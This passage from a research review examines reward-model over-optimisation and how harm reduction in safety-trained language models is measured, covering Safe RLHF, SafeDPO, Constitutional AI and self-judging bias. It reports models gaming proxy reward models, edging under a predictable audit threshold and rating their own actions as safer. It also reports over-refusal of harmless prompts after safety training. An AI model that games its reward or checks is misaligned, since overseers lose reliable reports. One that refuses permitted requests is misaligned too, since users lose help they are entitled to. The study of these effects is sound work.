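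*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well a reward model works in training. Among reward models that write out their judgments as text, those that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed test sets, but language models trained against them usually turned out worse. Larger reward models again gave better results, even when they were already larger than the language model being trained. The limits of the OpenAI experiment apply here too, because this study also used a learned gold standard.

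Wang and colleagues' results also bear on judges from the same family as the model under test. Each proxy scored responses from its own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to the other family's proxy, but further optimisation did not widen this advantage. A constant advantage cancels out when the same judge scores a model before and after training, but not when the judge compares models from different families.

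### Limiting drift from the starting model

The usual safeguard is to penalize drift from the starting model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Bai and colleagues used a multiple of 0.001 and thought the penalty probably made little difference. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty.

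Stopping early can still be useful. Wang and colleagues multiplied their drift penalty by 0.005 and credit it with making their gold scores level off instead of collapse. With a looser penalty of 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. But even in the runs where quality did not fall noticeably, around half of the proxy's gain was unconfirmed. A drift penalty can therefore prevent a fall in quality while leaving the training score badly inflated.

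A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation may also prevent much of the improvement. When Coste and colleagues trained against a single reward model with noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. A weight of 0.01 was enough when they used several reward models together.

### Ensembles of reward models

Combining reward models is meant to cancel errors they don't share. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They followed the gold-and-proxy design but reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. In best-of-n selection, the plain average still over-optimised when the labels were noisy, but the lowest score and the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation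 even at n = 12,500, with gold scores up to about 75% higher than with single reward models. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding the small drift penalty eliminated it.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. On a summarisation task with best-of-n selection, ensembles whose members came from different original training runs won 90% of comparisons with the starting model. Ensembles from a single original run won 87.3%, and individual reward models won 85.3%. The larger T5 reward model, which shared their preference data, judged these comparisons. In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not reliably remove it.

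Some errors persisted because all the reward models in an ensemble shared them. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Penalizing disagreement between the reward models does nothing in such cases, because they agree.

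Adding more reward models helps only up to a limit, as the variances from the earlier table show. Averaging five reward models cuts the private error's variance from 0.5 to 0.1 but leaves the shared error's variance at 0.5. Quality then accounts for 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of a rise in the score, up from 50% with one model. With unlimited reward models, it would account for 1/1.5, or 67%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the same limit without a gold model. It trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, using several language models to evaluate the solutions. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but with extended training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

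### Fresh labels and random audits

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the trained model's responses, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds. To check whether the new labels helped beyond adding more data, Bai and colleagues trained two models with identical settings on equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 of the original comparisons, while the other used an even mixture of original, intermediate and recent ones. Workers clearly preferred the second model. This test covered only helpfulness, so it gives no evidence about harmful output.

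Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of additional rounds. If k rounds cover the same total distance d as one round, and α and β stay constant, the final gold score is higher by βd log k. On this estimate, going from one round to two raises the score as much as going from two to four. New rounds don't reduce the inflation that comes from selecting on random error, because they leave α unchanged.

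Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a gold reward model to simulate new human labels each round. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than the other ways of managing the data. For most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Because the labels were simulated, the experiment could not test whether human annotators would repeat the same mistakes.

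Wang and colleagues tested a method that needs fewer trusted labels by auditing only a fraction of the responses during training. An audited response received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties. Raising the share of audited responses from 2% to 20% increased the win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with severe penalties barely improved on no audits at all.

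Auditing random responses worked as well, per audit, as targeting those that the training proxy scored suspiciously higher than a proxy from another family did. Targeting also gave the model a rule to exploit. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which Wang and colleagues see as a first sign that training can teach a model to avoid a predictable check.

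## Safe RLHF: three rounds of training and a fall from 53% to 2%

The gold-and-proxy experiments judged quality with a learned model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead had people count harmful responses before and after preference training. They also scored the same models with a cost model and GPT-4, so readers can compare several measures of the same change.

The Peking University team started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. Three rounds of training produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the latest model answered thousands of prompts and crowdworkers labelled the answers. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models on the labels and used them to train the next Beaver. Before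 the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model by hand (red-teaming) and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

According to the crowdworkers, 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts were harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Workers checked each answer, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). The categories include terrorism, child abuse and self-harm, but also lying, "controversial topics" and politics. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14.

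The definition of harmful output is broad. One red-team prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. Beaver-v2 replied that restrictions could reduce overcrowding and keep up standards, and Safe RLHF lists the reply as a successful attack. Another team might call it an ordinary contribution to a debate. Under a narrower definition, the rates before and after training would probably both be lower.

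After labelling answers for safety, workers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A single ranking would leave each worker to decide which matters more. When the researchers tried this, workers agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53% when they judged safety separately.

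### A cost model with a meaningful zero

An ordinary reward model learns only differences between scores, so no particular score marks the border between harmful and harmless. The Safe RLHF cost model learns this border from the safety labels. Write C(y) for the cost of response y, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a pair in which workers ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, training minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

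where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual reward-model loss, with "more harmful" in place of "better". The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of zero. A cost of 2 then means a predicted probability of σ(2), or 88%, that the response is harmful.

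The later conference version, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), tests what the extra terms contribute. A model trained on the rankings alone ordered 69.5% of pairs correctly but matched the safety labels on only 55.4% of responses, so it was almost useless for counting harmful responses even though it ranked harm fairly well. With the extra terms, the first-round cost model ordered 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the labels.

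### Training under a limit on harm

Ideally, training would maximise the average reward for helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the researchers limited the average cost instead:

maximise average R(y), subject to average C(y) + d ≤ 0.

Safe RLHF set d to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the later rounds, so the later rounds required an average cost of −3 or lower. A model can meet this limit and still give some very harmful responses, because the limit applies to the average cost and doesn't directly restrict the harmful-output rate.

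To apply the limit, the algorithm subtracts λ × (average cost + d) from the average reward. The weight λ rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it. The researchers compared this adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still gave worse results than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

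### Four results for the same models

For evaluation, the researchers trained a "unified" cost model on an even mixture of labels from all three rounds. They also asked GPT-4 and crowdworkers to compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the results to Elo ratings.

| Measure | Judge | Change from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a cost above zero | Unified cost model | From about half to a minority |
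| Elo rating for harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268.31 |
| Elo rating for harmlessness | Crowdworkers | +237.98 |
| Responses labelled harmful | Crowdworkers | From 53.08% to 2.45% |

The Elo gains correspond to Beaver-v3 winning about 82% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B according to GPT-4, and about 80% according to the workers. These results are roughly consistent with the human counts. The counts would imply a win rate of 75%, or about 194 Elo points, if an idealised judge gave Beaver-v3 a win rate of 50% plus half the difference between the two models' harmful-output rates. The extra 44 points in the workers' rating may come from preferences between two harmless responses, or between two harmful ones.

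Dai and colleagues give exact harmful-output rates only for the first and last models, and show the intermediate ones as bars in a chart. Their counts of training pairs provide another rough view of the progress. Each round's responses came from the most recent model, so the labels collected in rounds one, two and three describe Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2:

| Model that wrote the responses | Labelled pairs | Pairs with two harmful responses | Harmful share of responses in the pairs |
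|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 31,335 | 13,687 | 51% |
| Beaver-v1 | 30,523 | 6,339 | 30% |
| Beaver-v2 | 33,300 | 1,973 | 11% |

The last column only approximates a harmful-output rate, because the same response can appear in several pairs. The prompts also changed, as later rounds included red-team attacks but also many more safety prompts that earlier models already handled well. Still, the 51% for Alpaca-7B is close to its 53.08% on the evaluation prompts, and the figures fall steadily over the rounds.

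### Where each judge's labels came from

Safe RLHF never used the unified cost model as a training signal, so it is similar in that respect to Anthropic's test reward model. But the unified model learned from the same pool of labels as the cost models that were used for training, so it can share their errors.

Dai and colleagues also used the unified cost model to choose the Beaver models. Because long training against one cost model could lead to over-optimisation, they compared several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each training run, using the unified models' scores and human ratings on a small test set. They gave the full evaluation only to checkpoints that did well, so neither the unified cost model nor the human evaluation was fully held out. Choosing among a few checkpoints can inflate scores much less than thousands of training steps can, so the effect on the human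 results is probably small.

The project's own crowdworkers produced the final safety labels. A local annotation firm had tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, who had to match the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and required 90% agreement before accepting it. These checks made the labels more consistent, but the workers also learned the researchers' view of harm from them. Any gap in that view would affect both the training labels and the final count.

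The 2.45% is a self-labelled safety score because its labels come from the same source as the training signal. It is still better evidence than a score from the cost model, since people read Beaver-v3's responses. If training had exploited a weakness in the cost model, a worker who recognised the resulting harm could still see it.

GPT-4 was the only held-out judge, as it played no part in training or in choosing the checkpoints. But its instructions named the same 14 categories, and its harmlessness score partly reflected helpfulness. It was told to favour responses that followed the user's instructions, and to expect more helpful information from responses that were already safe. It also gave only relative ratings for the Beaver models, so its results support the improvement but don't confirm the 2.45% figure.

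All the judges used prompts that the team had assembled. Some were written for the 14 categories, some came from public datasets, and the rest were 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, including prompts chosen because an earlier Beaver had failed on them. The researchers kept the public evaluation prompts out of training, but do not say whether they also kept out the red-team evaluation prompts. Even if they did, Beaver-v3 had trained on other prompts from the same attacks.

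### What 85.83% accuracy would do to the rates

The unified cost model matched the workers' safety labels on 85.83% of its test responses. Suppose it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and that its accuracy does not change as the language model changes. Its sensitivity and specificity are then both 85.83%, and the reported rate is

p = 0.8583r + 0.1417(1 − r).

If the crowdworkers' rates are correct, the cost model would label 52.2% of Alpaca-7B's outputs and 15.9% of Beaver-v3's as harmful. The 95% reduction would look like 69%, and a model that produced no harmful outputs would still get a rate of 14.2%.

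These assumptions are only illustrative, because the same accuracy can come from very different errors. If half of the test responses were harmful, all three judges in this table would be 85.83% accurate:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate, Alpaca-7B | Reported rate, Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.66% | 95% | 43.0% | 6.8% |
| 85.83% | 85.83% | 52.2% | 15.9% |
| 95% | 76.66% | 61.4% | 25.1% |

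The cost model's accuracy also fell after the first round. The first round's model matched 95.62% of the safety labels in its test data, but the second round's matched 84.54% and the third's 85.88%. One possible cause is that the responses became harder to judge, though the models and test data also differed between rounds. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would suit. The researchers call such cases partial harmfulness and describe them as an intermediate stage on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless.

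High accuracy also means less when harm is rare. About 11% of the responses in the third round's pairs were harmful. If the test data had the same mix, a judge that labelled every response safe would be about 89% accurate, more accurate than the third-round cost model, even though it would miss every harmful response.

### What the human count supports

The crowdworkers' figures are strong evidence that the rate of harmful responses fell substantially on these prompts. If the true rate had stayed at 53%, the workers would have missed more than 95% of Beaver-v3's harmful responses. Even if they missed half, the true rate would be only about 4.9%. GPT-4's ratings also make it unlikely that the human labels failed completely.

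The 66.53% agreement on safety probably measures how often workers ranked two answers the same way, rather than how often they agreed that an answer was harmful, because Dai and colleagues compare it with agreement on a single overall ranking. It therefore probably doesn't undermine the final harmful-response rate of 2.45%. That low rate also supports this reading. If two workers gave the same safety label 66.53% of the time, and each made errors independently and equally in both directions, each would be wrong on about 21% of responses. Even a harmless model would then get a rate of about 21%, well above 2.45%.

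The exact value of 2.45% is less certain and may not apply elsewhere. People with another view of politically controversial answers could get a different rate, and so could the same workers with a new set of attacks. The training and evaluation covered only single exchanges, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user tries to wear down a refusal over several messages.

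The study does not measure over-refusal separately. Beaver-v3's Elo rating for helpfulness, based on the workers' judgements, rose by 363.86 points, so the model did not simply give curt refusals. But helpfulness on prompts about harm is weak evidence of how often a model refuses harmless requests. Beaver-v3 refused to list any advantages of restricting access to education, which lowers its harmful-output rate under the project's definition but would not help a student preparing for a debate.

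### The Beaver models as yardsticks

Human labels for the three rounds cost about $70,000. Each round needed about two weeks of labelling and another week of quality control. Dai and colleagues released their data, and other researchers can score thousands of responses at little expense with the published Beaver cost models. Many researchers also train on PKU-SafeRLHF, the public dataset that grew out of the project. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a version with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which its creators used to train new reward and cost models.

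This reuse often makes the judge more similar to the training signal than it was in the original study. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the Beaver-v1.0 cost model both to provide the training signal for harm and to evaluate the result. A low cost in that evaluation shows that training lowered the cost model's scores, but it isn't independent evidence that harm fell by as much.

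*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method meant to meet a safety limit with high probability. Its researchers trained their own cost model on the project's harm labels, used it in training, and then plotted test responses by the same model's scores, with zero as the line between harmless and harmful. A guarantee of this kind applies to the cost model's scores, and extends to harmful output only as far as those scores are right about the trained model's responses.

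*BeaverTails* uses one fixed cost model to score Alpaca-7B before and after Safe RLHF. This avoids the kind of drift that affected Perspective, but does not remove errors that the cost model shares with the training signal.

### SafeDPO under several judges

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare case in which the Beaver cost models, GPT-4 and new human raters all judged models trained on the project's labels. The method is a variant of direct preference optimisation that needs no cost model. It starts with pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness and swaps the order when the preferred response is harmful and the other is safe. It discards pairs in which both are harmful, then trains on the rest, with an optional extra push away from the harmful responses.

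The researchers trained SafeDPO and their own version of Safe RLHF on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Both started from the same Alpaca model, which had already gone through ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset. The automatic judges scored one response to each test prompt, and the human raters judged two responses from each model to 100 of the prompts.

| Judge and measure | Starting model | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
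|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1.0 cost model, average cost | 1.0 | −11.8 | −7.7 |
| Beaver-v1.0 cost model, harmful | 54.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Unified cost model, average cost | 0.8 | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Unified cost model, harmful | 54.5% | 11.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4, harmful | 47.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| Human raters, harmful | 57.0% | 6.8% | 5.7% |

The Beaver-v1.0 cost model gives Safe RLHF by far the best average cost, but the unified cost model puts SafeDPO ahead. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal to over-optimisation. Their Safe RLHF model had been trained against a cost model with nearly the same data and design as Beaver-v1.0, so it had learned to produce responses that Beaver-v1.0 would also score well. The helpfulness ranking reversed too, with the v1.0 reward model placing Safe RLHF well above a model trained only for helpfulness and the unified reward model placing it well below.

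Even the Beaver-v1.0 cost model classified fewer SafeDPO responses as harmful, so the reversal appears only in the average cost. Safe RLHF had apparently pushed many already harmless responses much further below zero, which improves the average without making any more responses harmless. A developer using this cost model would therefore have picked Safe RLHF based on average cost, but SafeDPO based on the number of responses scoring above zero.

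Kim and colleagues describe the unified cost model as an independent evaluator. It was more independent than Beaver-v1.0, but it was trained on labels from the same project that produced SafeDPO's training labels. GPT-4 and the human raters are better checks. Both sets of results show that the two methods greatly reduced harm, but they differ on the gap between the methods. In the human results, the gap is 1.1 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of roughly 2.4 points with 200 responses per model. GPT-4's rate of zero for SafeDPO also looks too low compared with the raters' 5.7%, although the raters saw only some of the prompts.

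These results also differ sharply from the symmetric example, which has a false-alarm rate of 14.2%. The unified cost model flagged only 3.1% of SafeDPO's responses, so even if every flag was a mistake, its false-alarm rate on them was only slightly above 3%. Using 14.2% to correct the SafeDPO rate would give a negative number.

The new human ratings offer some outside support for the original Safe RLHF result. A different group of raters, judging a retrained model, found a fall from 57% to 6.8%. Kim and colleagues used a different training set-up and took their prompts from the dataset's own test split, so this was not an exact replication, but it suggests that the large improvement did not depend on the original team's crowdworkers.

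The raters also disagreed with the automatic judges about helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told them to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, and the raters marked 87% of the starting model's responses as helpful, against about 50% for both trained models. GPT-4 gave the trained models much higher helpfulness scores than the starting model, partly because it tended to call harmful answers unhelpful even when they answered the question. The training labels also did not fully separate helpfulness from harm. In one example, a user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing, and one response urges the user to calm down. Kim and colleagues say the dataset often labels that kind of response as the more helpful one.

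A further test used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, as the judge. Safe RLHF refused 3.2% of the safe prompts in whole or in part and gave harmful responses to 15.5% of the unsafe ones. SafeDPO gave no harmful responses but refused 12.4% (31) of the safe prompts. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the human raters could hardly tell the two models apart, and the difference in over-refusal would not have shown up.

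## Training and testing with AI-generated safety labels

The human labels used in Safe RLHF were slow and expensive to collect. Developers can avoid much of that expense by having a language model choose the less harmful response in each pair. The same language model can then score the trained model's responses for almost no money, and a developer may report a fall in harm that no person or independent judge has checked.

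### AI labels judged by people

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes how Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with a model's labels while keeping human labels for helpfulness. A model trained only for helpfulness answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against written principles, and rewrote them. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and used it to generate pairs of responses. Anthropic gave a feedback model each pair, along with one of 16 principles and a multiple-choice question about which response was better. The model's probabilities for the two options were used as the label, so a pair could be labelled, for example, 80% in favour of one response. Anthropic trained the reward model on about 183,000 of these pairs and 135,000 human helpfulness comparisons.

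Crowdworkers made about 8,100 harmlessness comparisons between 24 model snapshots, and rated the models trained on AI labels as more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of the gap may come from a change in instructions. Anthropic told these workers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless, whereas the workers who labelled the earlier training data had often rewarded evasive answers. The older models could therefore lose comparisons for evasiveness that their training labels had encouraged.

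Anthropic also reported an absolute harmfulness score. Workers who had tried to get harmful responses from a model rated their success from 0 to 4, and Anthropic fine-tuned a language model to predict those ratings. It averaged the predictions over 256 responses to each of 64 held-out prompts. The score fell as training on AI labels continued, and rose for a model trained only for helpfulness. It is an average predicted rating, not the share of responses that were harmful, and Anthropic warned that workers may have used the scale differently from one another. But because the predictions were learned from human ratings, they did not just reproduce the feedback model's labels.

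With too much training, the models became overly harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. A count of harmful responses would miss the reassurance, because it is harmless. Anthropic also found that when the feedback model reasoned step by step, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because training on the original values produced more extreme responses.

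In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels using Google's PaLM 2 models. Human evaluators judged 64% of the fine-tuned starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human preferences and 88% after training on AI preferences. The harmful-output rates were therefore 36%, 24% and 12%. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but they show that training on AI labels can reduce harm as judged by people. These rates do not show whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

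### When the labeller is also the judge

The evaluation is circular if the model that labelled the training pairs also scores the result. In the earlier variance example, testing with a separate reward model exposed half of the inflation in the training score, whereas testing with the training reward model would expose none of it.

Testing with a different model but the same labelling prompt makes the test only partly independent of the training labels. The second model may flag harm that the first one missed, but it uses the same written definition. If the prompt leaves out a category of harm, neither model is instructed to count it.

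When the model under training scores its own responses, training changes the judge as well as the responses. If training makes the model rate borderline answers as less harmful, its reported harmful-output rate could fall even if its answers stayed the same. An evaluator can test for this by having the trained model re-score the starting model's responses and checking whether the rate is lower than when the starting model scored them.

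A model can label its own training pairs without closing the loop. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, present such a method, called DLMA. A Llama 2 model answers each question twice, once with an instruction to follow strict ethical guidelines and once with an instruction that ethics don't matter. The instructions do not always have the intended effect, so the model also scores each pair. Write π(a | p₊, q) for the probability that it gives answer a to question q under the ethical instruction, and π(a | p₋, q) for the probability under the other one. The score is

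R = log[π(a₁ | p₊, q) / π(a₁ | p₋, q)] − log[π(a₂ | p₊, q) / π(a₂ | p₋, q)].

If the ethical instruction makes a₁ eight times as probable and a₂ half as probable, R = log 8 − log 0.5, or about 2.8. A positive score means a₁ is preferred. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on the pairs. The higher the score, the larger the gap the model is trained to put between the two responses, up to a limit.

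Liu and colleagues measured the result with GPT-4 and the public Beaver-v1.0 cost model, neither of which had supplied training labels, rather than with this score. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter DLMA model to its starting model in 55% of comparisons and the starting model in 8%, and the rest were ties. The average cost fell from 6.28 to 1.92, still in the cost model's harmful range (above zero). For the 13-billion-parameter model, it fell from 6.05 to −1.11.

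Neither judge produced a harmful-output rate. GPT-4 was told to prioritize harmlessness but also to consider helpfulness and detail. People who checked GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of responses agreed with 85% to 87% of them, but they did not label the trained models' output.

The same study shows why the self-assigned score would have been a poor test. The score agreed with human labels on 79.4% of the pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model had written under the two instructions, but on only 51.0% of pairs from the original dataset, about the same as chance. This may be because the score picks up traces of the instruction behind each response, which other text does not contain. The trained model answers without either instruction, so the 79.4% may not apply to its responses.

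### Rating the same action as safer

Besides the problem of shared errors, self-judging is biased because models give more favourable ratings to text that appears to be their own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) tested this with ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers presented the same content neutrally, as part of the reply the model was writing, or as one of its earlier replies. The study reports 4,500 samples of ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer-use scenarios, although the datasets it lists add up to 3,500.

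The clearest result comes from 65 high-risk scenarios, such as clicking a link in a scam email. Models gave these actions an average risk rating of 82 out of 100 in the neutral format and 61 when the action appeared in an earlier reply, a drop of 20.4 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 22.4). The drop was 15.6 points when the action and the rating were in the same reply. The abstract of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* gives the effect as 20%, but a drop of 20.4 from 82 is about 25%. The effect was smaller for open-ended factual answers. Models raised their correctness rating in 34.1% of cases and lowered it in 15.9%, with an average rise of 0.97 points out of 10.

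A shift of this size could make a model appear safer even if its behavior had not changed. If an evaluator counted every rating of 70 or more as harmful, an action rated 82 in the neutral format and 61 in the other would count as harmful only in the neutral format. A before-and-after comparison is most vulnerable to this error if the judge sees the starting model's responses as quoted text but scores the trained model's responses in the conversation where that model wrote them.

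In the computer-use scenarios, the researchers had inserted the actions into the conversation, so the models were not rating their own choices. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether it mattered who had actually produced the work being rated. They had models write fixes for software bugs and rate whether the fixes were correct, then ran each project's tests to check. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one.

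When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as its earlier reply, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings rose more for failing fixes than for working ones, so subtracting a constant would not correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the format presented them as Claude's own. In another test, on code with security flaws, self-rating made approval five times as likely.

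Khullar and colleagues also found evidence that models do not generally excuse their own work. Telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than 0.5 points out of 10. The conversation format caused the large shifts, especially when the model really had written the text. Moving the text to a new conversation largely avoided these shifts, but allowing more reasoning did not reliably help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, likewise found that models were more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

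A safety evaluation can therefore avoid most of this bias with little extra effort by giving the judge each response as quoted text in a new conversation. This does not remove errors that the judge shares with the training labels.

### A self-verified reward under six judges

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *SHALLOWDEFEND* that training with a reward based on a model's own safety decision can produce improvements that other judges confirm. They trained models to resist attacks spread over several messages. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent and decides whether to comply or refuse. The "self-verified" reward is 1 if the final decision is correct for the known type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. The correct decision is to refuse in conversations built from harmful requests and to comply in ordinary ones.

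The correct label for this reward comes from how the researchers built the conversation, not from the model's opinion of whether its answer is safe, despite the reward's name. The reward also does not depend on the content of the reply, so a model could in principle write "refuse", then help anyway, and still receive full reward. Ruling that out requires judges who read the replies.

The researchers compared this reward with an external one, in which the classifier HarmBench-13B judged the final reply. The main evaluation used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge, and five other judges then scored the same models. The table gives harmful-output rates for versions of Qwen3-8B on human-written multi-turn attacks, the hardest of the five safety benchmarks. MTSA is the best of the competing methods on this benchmark.

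| Judge | Before training | MTSA | External reward | Self-verified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 77.7% | 29.1% | 36.9% | 24.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61.8% | 19.9% | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 60.3% | 25.0% | 25.4% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 46.9% | 15.3% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55.7% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 21.2% |
| HarmBench-13B | 57.2% | 19.0% | 25.3% | 16.0% |

After training with the self-verified reward, the harmful-output rate ranges from 11.5% to 24.8%, depending on the judge. The relative reduction is more consistent across judges, at 62% to 75%. Part of the reduction came from the new prompt format, which alone cut the gpt-5-mini rate from 77.7% to 53.1% when applied to the original model.

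On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified reward ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of the five benchmarks and five additional judges, while the external reward fell outside the top two in nine. Averaged over these judges, the self-verified reward led the strongest competing method by 7.1 percentage points on one benchmark and by 2.6 on the human-written attacks, although MTSA scored better on those attacks under Qwen3Guard.

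Ma and colleagues describe all five additional judges as held out from training. This is true for the model trained with the self-verified reward, but HarmBench-13B supplied the reward for the externally rewarded model. HarmBench-13B's scores put the externally rewarded model slightly ahead on one benchmark, with a harmful-output rate of 3.1% against 3.6%, but behind both MTSA and the self-verified version on the human-written attacks, so a model does not always score better than others on the judge used to train it.

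The results do not show that self-verified rewards are better in general. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average harmful-output rate, as judged by gpt-5-mini, was 7.1% with the external reward and 9.6% with the self-verified one. Both rewards also increased over-refusal. Qwen3-8B originally refused 7.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It refused 16.8% after training with the external reward and 26.4% after training with the self-verified reward, which also led to less harmful output. The attacks followed fixed scripts, and an attacker who adapted to the model's replies might get different results.

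### Different labels for the same pairs

The rewards in the *SHALLOWDEFEND* comparison differed in several ways, whereas *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) changed only the labels. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same 443 pairs of responses by two methods. In the direct method, the model read each response and returned a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance". In the rule-based method, it answered narrower questions, such as whether the prompt asked for step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned the answers into verdicts. Both methods ranked the verdicts in the same order.

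The methods chose the same response in 350 pairs and opposite responses in 93, or 21%. The researchers then trained Google's Gemma 4 12B on each set of labels, with five random seeds per set:

| Refusals after training | Rule-based labels | Direct labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones | 40.47% | 45.58% | −5.11 points (−5.53 to −4.69) |
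| Toxic prompts | 85.01% | 84.76% | +0.24 points (−0.10 to 0.59) |

The first difference corresponds to about 67 of the 1,319 harmless prompts. A developer who tested only the toxic prompts would have detected no difference between the models. The same labelling model also gave opposite labels depending on how the researchers questioned it, so naming the model is not enough to describe where labels came from.

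Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory. The rule-based method had helped select the pairs, and the intervals reflect only variation between training runs. A pattern-matching program checked the first 400 characters of each response for refusals, so the toxic-prompt result measures refusals, not the rate of harmful output. The experiment also does not show which labels were more accurate.

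In a separate check of the rule-based method, the labelling model returned usable answers for 192 of 200 prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and related to self-harm. In those eight cases, the model wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of completing the form. Automatic labelling can therefore leave out many of the cases that a safety dataset most needs, even when 96% of its outputs are valid.

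### Who writes the answers

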